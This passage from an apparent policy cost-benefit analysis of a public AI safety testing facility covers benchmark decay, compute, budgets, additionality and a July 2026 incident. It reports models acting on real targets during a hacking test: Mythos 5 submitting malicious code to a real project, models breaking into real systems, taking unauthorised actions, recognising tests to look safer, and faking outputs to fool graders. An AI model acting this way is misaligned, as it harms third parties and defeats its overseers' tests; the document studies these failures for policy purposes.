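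At that pace, if a facility took three years to build, the length of the tasks models can manage would double ten times between when its designers chose the tests and when it opened. Models that started at one-hour tasks would be replaced by models that could manage tasks of about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work. A test suite designed for the earlier models would be far too easy to distinguish between the later ones. If the suite's value halves every year from the day of its design, only an eighth is left after three years. The benefit from all later use would then equal about two months at the initial rate, compared with about 17 months if the facility could have used the suite at once.

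METR revised its pool of tasks in January 2026, but by early March Anthropic's Opus 4.6 could do so many of them that METR could no longer measure it well. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast from that January that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of 24 hours. By early March, Cotra, who works at METR, already thought the forecast was much too low.

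The trend is more reliable than the estimate for any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in METR's figures for how long people take on its tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low. If the doubling time of 3.6 months changed by 10%, a three-year build would span about nine or eleven doublings instead of ten. The analyst could not rule out error from METR's recruitment, which may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks.

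Whether real work follows the same trend is less clear. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that the models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, real work would lag by about five doublings, or 18 months, and tests based on it would become outdated just as fast. But Naam found that task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, tests that imitate messy real work should stay useful longer than tidy ones.

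The Remote Labor Index is a test of that kind, and scores on it have risen just as quickly. It gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video animations, and human reviewers decide whether a paying client would accept the results. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit unrelated to the American government's center, developed it with Scale AI. When they released it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the best score was 16.1%, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The best score has therefore doubled about four times in thirteen months. One more doubling would bring it to 83%, where the index would start to lose its ability to separate good models from better ones.

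Some of that rise came from better tools and bigger budgets. In the July round, a second AI agent played a demanding client and sent poor work back for correction. The testers also set a budget of up to $150 per project for Fable 5, compared with $50 for the other models. An evaluation can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same, because someone may later build better tools around it. A finding that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack holds only for the tools and budget the testers gave it.

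Scoring methods also go out of date. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human reviewers with AI graders that it had calibrated on older models. The graders ranked newer models in roughly the right order, but gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times its true score. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a grader could discover only by opening the 3D model itself. A facility that automates its scoring to save money may have to pay people to recheck the graders with each new generation of AI models.

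### Published tests and tests that models recognise

A facility's results become less useful partly because its tests succeed. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, an article from the research group Epoch AI, note that developers sometimes train models to a benchmark, much as schools teach to an exam. A facility could slow this by keeping its tests secret, but then other testers could not use them.

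Suppose ten teams would each gain €1 million a year from a published suite with a one-year half-life. At a 3% discount rate, the suite is worth €13.8 million. If keeping it secret extends the half-life to three years but means only one team benefits, the suite is worth €3.8 million. Publication is clearly better with these invented figures. Secrecy makes more sense for the few tests used to decide whether a dangerous model gets released, where one team's use accounts for nearly all the value.

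Another problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. *AI Forge*, a guide to a research programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, warns that capable agents can "game" fixed benchmarks in this way. There are signs that this is becoming more common. After the July 2026 incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, the AI Security Institute replayed the scenario with other models. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much their behaviour had improved.

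A dangerous model that hides its behaviour is a worse problem than a test that has become too easy, because the model appears safe, whereas testers can see that they need harder questions when every model scores 95%. If the share of dangerous models detected by the test in the earlier example started at 80% and halved each year, the test's value would fall from €126 million to €48 million after one year and €9 million after two. The value would fall faster than the detection rate because false alarms would cost as much as before. The staff would not notice the decline unless they regularly checked the test on models with known faults.

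DARPA wants researchers to develop tests that change as they run, for example by disrupting the agent's surroundings and watching how it reacts. Such a test would cost more to build than a fixed list of questions. But if its usefulness had a half-life of three years instead of one, it would be worth about 2.8 times as much, which could justify a much higher cost.

### Computers

Hardware also loses value quickly. A three-year-old AI chip runs as fast as it did when it was installed, but by then a buyer can get more computing for the same money. Developers also keep adding capacity. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If that continued through a three-year build, the computing power sold each quarter would be about 16 times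 as large when the facility opened as when its managers ordered the chips.

How much a cluster's age matters depends on what the facility does. An old cluster can still simulate a company network for a model to attack, but it may be too small for experiments on the newest models. The managers could avoid part of this risk by renting computing instead of buying it. Suppose a cluster costs €30 million to buy and €3 million a year to run, or €39 million over three years. If renting the same computing full-time costs €18 million in the first year and 30% less each year than the year before, the three-year total is also about €39 million.

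If the cluster is in constant use, buying is slightly better than renting, because the facility still owns the old machines at the end. But testing often comes in bursts before a release. If the facility needs the cluster only two-fifths of the time, renting costs about €16 million, less than half the cost of buying. However, a commercial provider may not meet the security requirements for unreleased models, and may be short of capacity when testers need it. Shared national machines with priority access, such as those the British institute uses, partly avoid both problems.

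### Methods, staff and agreements

Some of what a facility produces should stay useful much longer than its tests. When the models change, researchers will still be able to use a method for measuring how often a test raises false alarms, and they will still know how to set up a secure network for an attack. A method for reading a model's internal workings might last for decades, or it might become useless as soon as developers change how they build models.

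Research with smaller initial benefits can be worth more overall if its results stay useful for longer. Suppose a year's work on tests initially brings benefits of €20 million a year, with a half-life of one year, while a year's work on methods initially brings €5 million a year, with a half-life of ten years. At a 3% discount rate, the tests are worth about €28 million and the methods about €50 million, so an official who compared only first-year benefits would fund the less valuable work. However, the ten-year half-life is a guess about the future of a young field, whereas the tests' early benefits are much easier to check.

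Experienced staff probably also keep much of their value, because models are still poor at the work that needs the most judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, the best models averaged 65% on tasks that included planning research projects, when Hong and colleagues judged them by the standards Epoch AI applies to its own employees. Staff may therefore not keep their advantage in judgement for a whole career.

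Agreements with developers are more likely to end suddenly than to fade. The formula still applies, because a constant yearly chance of losing something reduces its expected value in the same way as steady decay. If a developer has a 20% chance each year of withdrawing access, d is about 0.22, and the agreement is worth about four years of access. At 5%, it would be worth about 12 years. A law requiring developers to cooperate could therefore triple the agreement's value if it lowered the chance from 20% to 5%, even if the facility ran no additional tests.

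### A shorter salary premium

The estimate for the illustrative facility's trainees followed the LHC appraisal in assuming that their higher pay would last for 40 years, which made one year's cohort worth €27 million. If the premium lasts only five years, the benefit is:

100 × €11,800 × (1 − 1.03⁻⁵)/0.03 ≈ €5.4 million

The other benefits stay at €8.5 million, so the gap between the facility's benefits and its €100 million cost grows:

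| How long the salary premium lasts | Training benefit (€ million) | Gap (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 27.3 | 64.2 |
| 20 years | 17.6 | 73.9 |
| 10 years | 10.1 | 81.4 |
| 5 years | 5.4 | 86.1 |

With a five-year premium, the facility's measured benefits cover only 14% of its cost. In a country of 50 million adults, each would have to be willing to pay €1.72 a year to close the gap, compared with €1.28 under the longer premium. That is still a small sum, so the shorter premium weakens the collider method's lower bound more than it weakens the case for the facility.

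The same change would leave the LHC with a loss of roughly €1.5 billion, because cutting its training benefit in proportion would remove about €4.4 billion.

Five years may be too short an estimate for AI safety. A person who learned to test the models of 2026 has also learned how to design an experiment and how attackers think, and a good first job often leads to a better second one. The estimate might also be too long if AI systems soon do most of the work. The salary evidence from the LHC cannot settle this, and collecting evidence that could settle it would take years.

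### Whether to wait

If AI keeps making research cheaper, a government might do better to postpone some of it. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which came out only a few months later, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study tested a single task with an easily measured result, so it is weak evidence about research that depends on judgement.

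Suppose a study costs €10 million today and would cost €5 million next year, and its result would be worth €3 million a year for a long time. Doing the study now rather than next year brings €3 million of extra benefit but costs about €5 million more, so the facility should wait. If the cost would halve again the following year, waiting a second year would save only €2.5 million and lose €3 million of benefit, so the facility should do the study after one year.

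Florio and colleagues could not make such a calculation for the LHC because they considered the cost of delaying its discoveries completely unknown. For a safety test, the cost of delay is sometimes obvious. If a developer plans to release a model in June, a test that arrives in September is too late to inform that decision, even if it costs less by then. If going without a result for a year would leave a 10% chance of a €1 billion loss, waiting that year costs €100 million on average, so saving €5 million on the test doesn't justify the delay.

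Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI may be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, AI that speeds up the testers' work would also bring forward the models they have to test. A government that waits for research to become cheaper could therefore have less time to do it.

The argument for waiting therefore applies to only some of the facility's spending. Large fixed test suites and computers for future projects are good candidates for delay, but a core team is not, because a government can't recruit and vet a hundred specialists in the week that a developer offers access to a new model. Whether to delay long-term research on making models behave as intended depends on how soon society will need the results. Someone who expects very dangerous models within three years should be willing to pay today's high price for that research.

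### Budgets in stages

A government can also commit money in stages and decide at each one whether to continue. Suppose a testing programme costs €100 million a year for three years. After the first year, officials will know whether developers act on its findings. If they do, the programme is worth €180 million in each of the next two years. If they don't, it is worth €20 million in each. The two outcomes are equally likely.

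A government that commits to all three years can expect benefits of €100 million in each of the last two, just enough to cover their cost. If it can stop after the first year, it continues only when the programme works, and then gains a net €80 million in each of the next two years. If the programme has a 50% chance of working, the right to stop is worth €80 million, ignoring discounting. The reasoning is the same as in Arrow and Fisher's work on irreversible development.

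Staging may deter good researchers, because the programme could close within a year. If it drove away enough of them to lower the benefit of a successful programme from €180 million to €140 million a year, the gain from staging would fall by half. Staging also requires officials who are willing to stop the programme. If a programme employs hundreds of people and a minister has announced it, it will probably get its next stage even when the evidence is weak.

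DARPA runs AI Forge with the US National Science Foundation and NIST's testing center to try to keep research questions current without rebuilding a whole programme. Its guide sets out 15 challenges on understanding how models work, keeping them under human control and protecting them from attack, and DARPA plans to update it every six months. The programme will fund a series of short projects instead of one long one. It will also give university researchers access to large-scale computing and the latest models, so universities do not each have to buy machines that soon lose their value.

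If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they more than triple even in the six months between updates. DARPA partly avoids this problem by asking broad questions. One challenge is to find out why an AI system failed after a long series of steps, when investigators cannot see inside the model. That question will probably still matter in 2029, although few of today's tests for it will.

Frequent updates to the list of research questions could also do harm, since a doctoral student needs several years for a thesis and cannot start again every six months. One remedy is to apply each new list only to new projects. The choice of questions also needs some independence from AI companies. Eight leading ones took part in the January 2026 workshop where DARPA's challenges were agreed on. They know best which questions are already out of date, but they may prefer questions whose answers would not embarrass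 them.

A facility can commit different parts of its budget for different lengths of time. The illustrative facility might guarantee €50 million a year for staff over five years, rent €30 million of computing one year at a time, and review the remaining €20 million for tests and outside projects every six months. Researchers would have reasonably secure jobs, and the government could redirect up to half the budget within a year.

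## Whether the work would happen anyway, and whether it can do harm

The LHC's appraisers could assume fairly safely that its results would not exist without the collider and that its discoveries would do no harm. No company would have built a 27-kilometre ring to look for the Higgs boson, and nobody can use the particle's mass to make a weapon. *A CBA model for Research Infrastructure* (2021), a set of slides on the method, gives the alternative to the collider as "business as usual" and sets harmful side effects at zero.

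Some of an AI safety facility's work might happen without it, because AI companies test their own models and other governments run similar institutes. Economists call the results that would not have happened without the public money *additionality*. The work could also do harm, because a description of a model's weakness can help an attacker.

### Testing that already happens

No AI company seems to publish a full safety budget, but Anthropic has released a partial measure. In one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6% of the company's computing for AI research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research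 and development (a guess), safety's 6% share would be about $300 million a quarter, more than ten times AISI's planned budget for the same period.

The 6% figure is a poor guide to total effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a leading model. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work. Counting people gives a bleaker picture. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. The two estimates are compatible, since a small share of an enormous computing budget is still a lot of money.

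Effort also varies between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade and fails xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. OpenAI leads on risk assessment, partly because it works with a range of outside testers. A publicly funded test of a model from a company that does little testing will probably add more than another test of a model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

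*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. If that happens, outside evaluators may soon see more than they do now, and a nonprofit's staff could know more about an unreleased model than a government institute that tests it from outside.

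Other governments test models too. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of an international network of institutes, including Kenya, Singapore, the European Union and the United States. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models in August 2026. A British test of a model adds less if the Americans have already tested it and share the results.

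In September the White House asked the leading companies to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days and notes that AISI has no legal power to demand it. The episode supports the case for a country having its own testers, because another government may put its own interests first.

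### What a second test is worth

The earlier example valued a test at €126 million per model, assuming nobody else had tested it. If the developer's own test has already caught 60% of dangerous models, with no false alarms, about 0.8% of the models that pass are dangerous, instead of 2%. If the public facility's test then catches 80% of the dangerous ones, it is worth about €33 million per model, roughly a quarter of the original figure.

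That assumes the two tests miss different problems. If the public testers use similar methods and catch only 40% of what the developer missed, their test is worth less than €2 million, because the cost of false alarms cancels almost all the benefit. A public facility should therefore put a lot of effort into looking for problems that companies don't test for, even if its tests are less accurate overall.

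A developer loses money when its own staff find a reason to delay a release. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports industry insiders saying that the race between companies may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Independent public testers don't gain from an early launch, though they have their own biases, such as wanting to keep good relations with the companies that give them access.

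Government testers can also use secret information. An intelligence agency may know which attacks a hostile state is attempting, and can tell government testers what to look for without telling a company or nonprofit. This advantage is probably largest for hacking and biological weapons, and small for questions such as whether a chatbot flatters its users.

The third difference is open results. A company has little reason to give its rivals a good test, whereas AISI gives Inspect away. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to work with developers on shared technical practices, which could later become formal standards. One company could hardly do this for the others, although an industry association might.

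### If only 30% is additional

Under the collider method, the illustrative facility's training, software and outreach are worth €35.8 million. If 70% of these benefits would have arisen without the facility, the figure falls to €10.7 million, and the shortfall against the €100 million cost grows from €64 million to €89 million.

But somebody would have paid for at least part of the other 70%. If a company closes its own €5 million training scheme because the facility trains the same people, society gets no extra training, but the teachers and computers that the €5 million paid for can be used for something else. An analyst who removes the displaced benefits has to add the value of these freed resources. Otherwise, the calculation includes the cost of the new scheme and omits the saving from closing the old one.

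| What others would have spent on the displaced 70% | Additional benefits (€ million) | Resources freed (€ million) | Gap (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.7 | 0 | 89.3 |
| €25 million | 10.7 | 25 | 64.3 |
| €50 million | 10.7 | 50 | 39.3 |

The first row would apply if, for example, users of the facility's software would otherwise have used an existing free package, whose developers save nothing when a user leaves. In the second row, others would have spent about as much as the displaced benefits are worth, so the gap is the same as if all the benefits were additional. In the third row, the facility replaces something expensive and does better than the original calculation suggested.

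When public funding replaces research that AI companies would otherwise have paid for, taxpayers bear the expense and the companies keep the money. A standard cost-benefit analysis does not include this shift in who pays, but a minister may not want to spend public money on such work.

How the companies use the money also matters. An engineer's salary measures their value to the company, but their value to society could be much lower if they move from testing models to making them more powerful. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing between customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. In this model, moving computing from capability research to safety research gives people more time to learn about safety before each new ability arrives. A public facility that lets a company move computing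 the other way would presumably shorten that time. If the company used the freed computing to serve customers instead, the arrival dates of new abilities would not change.

Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether public research money displaces private money. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed the statistical studies in 2000 and found that about a third reported displacement. In the same year, Scott Wallsten found that American grants to small firms replaced the firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. In 2017, Sabrina Howell compared energy firms that had narrowly won or missed a similar grant and found that an early grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of attracting venture capital. Enrico Moretti and colleagues studied defence research in rich countries and found that a 10% rise in public funding led to about 5% more private research.

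Most of these studies concern money given to firms, which is a different kind of help from testing a company's models for free. Displacement seems most likely when the facility does a job that the company would otherwise have had to do before release, and least likely for work that no single company would pay for, such as a public tool.

There is little evidence from AI safety itself. The Alignment Project, which AISI said in February 2026 would fund 60 research projects, attracted both private and public money. But a company that contributed may have cut its own grants to outside researchers by the same amount.

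Public money can also displace private work by hiring the people who do it. Austan Goolsbee showed in 1998 that much of the American government's extra research spending had gone into higher pay for scientists, because the number of scientists can't rise quickly. If Olson's estimate is roughly right, a facility that hires 100 experienced safety researchers would employ a large share of a small field. Training new researchers more clearly adds to the total amount of work done, but it takes longer.

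### Findings that help attackers

Florio and colleagues assumed that the unknown value of the LHC's discoveries is not negative. Some discoveries from a facility that looks for ways to misuse AI could well have negative value if anyone can read them.

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported tests of a safeguard for downloadable biological models, in which developers leave dangerous material out of the training data. The safeguard worked, but it might not survive further training by a user. Developers need to know this so that they don't rely on the safeguard alone, but people who want to misuse such a model also learn that further training might defeat it.

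The usual way to limit harm from the research is to control what the facility publishes and when. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers who read about a flaw would cause €1 million of damage a day until developers repair it, which takes 30 days. Other researchers would gain €100,000 a day from knowing about it. Publishing at once would cause €30 million of damage, whereas telling the developers privately and waiting 30 days would cost researchers only €3 million in lost benefits. The facility should wait unless attackers are likely to find the flaw themselves in the meantime.

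Delaying publication of a flaw achieves much less when the flaw is in a downloadable model, because unrepaired copies stay in circulation. The choice is then closer to publishing now or never, and it depends on whether anyone other than the developer, such as a hospital or a network operator, could use the warning to protect themselves.

Withholding the most dangerous part of a result may not be enough either. The institute also tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting a tool to approved researchers gives less protection once a paper has described how it works. Facilities would then also have to be more careful about what their papers disclose, which would reduce the benefit of open results.

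### A passed test taken as proof of safety

A test result cannot make a decision worse, on average, if the decision-maker reads it correctly and gets it free. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967. In symbols, where *u(a)* is the outcome of choosing action *a*:

E[maxₐ E(u(a) | result)] ≥ maxₐ E(u(a))

The left side is the average outcome when the decision-maker sees the result before picking the best action. The right side is the outcome of picking one action in advance. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who has seen the result can still choose the action they would have chosen without it.

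The proof doesn't apply to someone who misreads the test result. In the earlier example, holding a model back costs €300 million and releasing a dangerous one costs €10 billion, so a minister should hold back any model with more than a 3% chance of being dangerous. Suppose the chance is 5%, and the facility has only the weak test, which catches 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. A model that passes still has about a 4.5% chance of being dangerous. A minister who understands this holds back even the models that pass, so the test is worth nothing.

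A minister who takes a pass as proof of safety releases about 90% of the models, which raises the average cost per model from €300 million to about €432 million. Even if the testers make no mistakes, the test then does an average of about €132 million of harm per model, which is more than the facility's whole budget.

Tests of how models behave are especially easy to misread. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A tester who only asked questions would have got reassuring answers. Mythos 5 also frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other developers' models, and advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important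 evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as unreal.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models attacked less often because of better training or because they recognised the test. An official who read only the lower attack rate would miss that disagreement.

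A facility can reduce the danger by reporting how often its tests miss known faults and how likely a model that passes is to be dangerous anyway. It could also refuse to let companies advertise its results. Even so, a minister under pressure to approve a model might consider only the fact that it passed.

Good's result also applies to attackers. A criminal who reads about a flaw can ignore the information, so on average publication either helps the criminal or makes no difference. More information can therefore benefit someone who uses it well without benefiting society.

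### Safer models, released sooner

Safety research might also encourage companies to take more risk. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded to seat belts and other safety devices by driving less carefully. Later studies mostly found a smaller effect than he did, but the same reasoning applies to AI.

Suppose a developer holds back a model because it has a 4% chance of being dangerous. New safety research cuts the chance to 2.5%, so the developer releases the model. The public faces a new risk, with an expected loss of €250 million, but society saves the €300 million that holding the model back would have cost. The research has a net benefit of €50 million, even though it has made the world slightly more dangerous.

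Safety research that lowers the chance of danger benefits society only if the developer holds models back at the right level of risk. Suppose a dangerous model would cause a €10 billion loss, of which the developer bears a tenth, and holding the model back costs the developer €300 million. The developer will then hold it back only if the chance of danger is above 30%. If research lowers the chance from 40% to 20%, the developer releases the model, which saves €300 million but exposes society to an expected loss of €2 billion. In this case, successful safety research does an expected €1.7 billion of harm.

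If the developer would have released a model anyway, the same research is purely beneficial. Lowering the chance of danger from 20% to 10% saves €1 billion. The overall effect therefore depends on how many models are close to the highest risk at which the developer would release them, and nobody has measured that. A law that stopped releases above a 3% risk would remove most of the problem, so the research is worth more in a country with such a law.

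Some safety research also adds to the abilities it was meant to keep safe. Training models on human judgements of their answers, a method that safety researchers helped to develop, made chatbots much better products. In Gan's model, a company usually loses little by fixing its safety spending before it knows how well the research will work, except when safety work also advances capability.

### The July 2026 accident

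The LHC's appraisers left side effects out partly because most of the collider is a hundred metres underground, where it causes no pollution. A testing centre for AI models that can use the internet has no such barrier. In its October 2026 account, the AI Security Institute describes a July test in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute calls this a serious incident, although it did no real-world harm.

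The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The testers had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters, as was normal practice, to find out what a capable attacker could do. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve by the intended route. These faults don't fully explain the behaviour, because a model also took unauthorised actions in runs where it had everything it needed.

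Nobody was watching the runs as they happened, so it took three days for general security monitoring to raise the alarm. Staff then stopped the tests within an hour. A human reviewer had rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public, suspicious of the code, had opened it in an isolated environment. AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result.

An analyst should count the expected harm from this accident even though the attacks failed. If such attempts would succeed one time in 20 and cause €200 million of damage each time they succeeded, the expected harm is €10 million (invented figures). The time of the software project's maintainers and of GitHub, which hosts the project, also counts, although neither was in the institute's budget. The clean-up counts too. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*,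 the institute's review of past tests covered close to four million messages. If 30 staff at €150,000 a year spent two months on the response, their time would add €750,000. For the illustrative facility, an accident on this scale would widen the year's gap from €64 million to about €75 million.

The interruption may have cost more than either, because AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests for about two months, and one important release in that time could have gone ahead without a test worth many millions.

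The accident also produced valuable information. AISI had never seen a model target real people in this way, and simulations could not easily have shown it because models may treat simulated people as unreal. An appraisal can count this information as a benefit of the facility if it also counts the costs of getting it.

Private testers have accidents too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The analyst should count only the difference in accident risk against the facility if a public test replaces a private one, and the whole risk if the public test is additional.

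### Adding accidents to the LHC appraisal

D'Adamo (2019), in *La Cost-Benefit Analysis delle grandi infrastrutture*, set out to add the accident costs missing from the LHC appraisal by estimating the collider's costs and benefits under different accident scenarios. She compared the risks with those of nuclear power plants, which have a long enough record of accidents to study statistically.

The comparison with a reactor probably overstates the collider's danger to its neighbours, because a reactor contains a large stock of radioactive fuel and a collider doesn't. The LHC's worst accident, in September 2008, released tonnes of helium into the tunnel, damaged dozens of magnets and stopped the machine for more than a year, but hurt nobody outside. Accidents would cancel the LHC's €2.9 billion surplus only if their expected cost were that large, as with a 10% chance of a €29 billion disaster.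 A reader who finds that absurd can reasonably leave accidents out of the LHC's total.

The same reader could not dismiss accidents so easily for an AI testing centre, and there is no good record from which to estimate how often they happen. Ten of AISI's 122 runs (8%) involved unauthorised actions. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access (0.002%). AISI's rate is nearly 4,000 times Anthropic's, but much of the difference arises because AISI included lesser actions and gave every model internet access. An analyst who treated either rate as typical of AI testing could be very wrong about next year's tests.

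### Containment and the cost of not testing

AISI resumed most of its testing at the end of September 2026. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of each test, and a review of how staff design the tests. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's public authority on computer security, helped with the work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests.

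Tighter containment can make a test less realistic, and so less likely to catch a dangerous model. In the earlier example, lowering the detection rate from 80% to 70% reduces the value of the test by about €19 million per model. If full isolation had that effect and prevented an expected €10 million of accidents a year, it would lose more value than it saved, even at a facility that informed only one release a year. Limits that let a model download its tools but not send messages to strangers would probably remove most of the danger without making the test much less realistic.

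Closing the facility would prevent accidents in its tests, but the models would still exist. Some organisations already have invitation-only access to Mythos 5, without the filters built into its sister model Fable 5. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests, but if it occurs there, the first person to notice might be a customer who wasn't looking for it.
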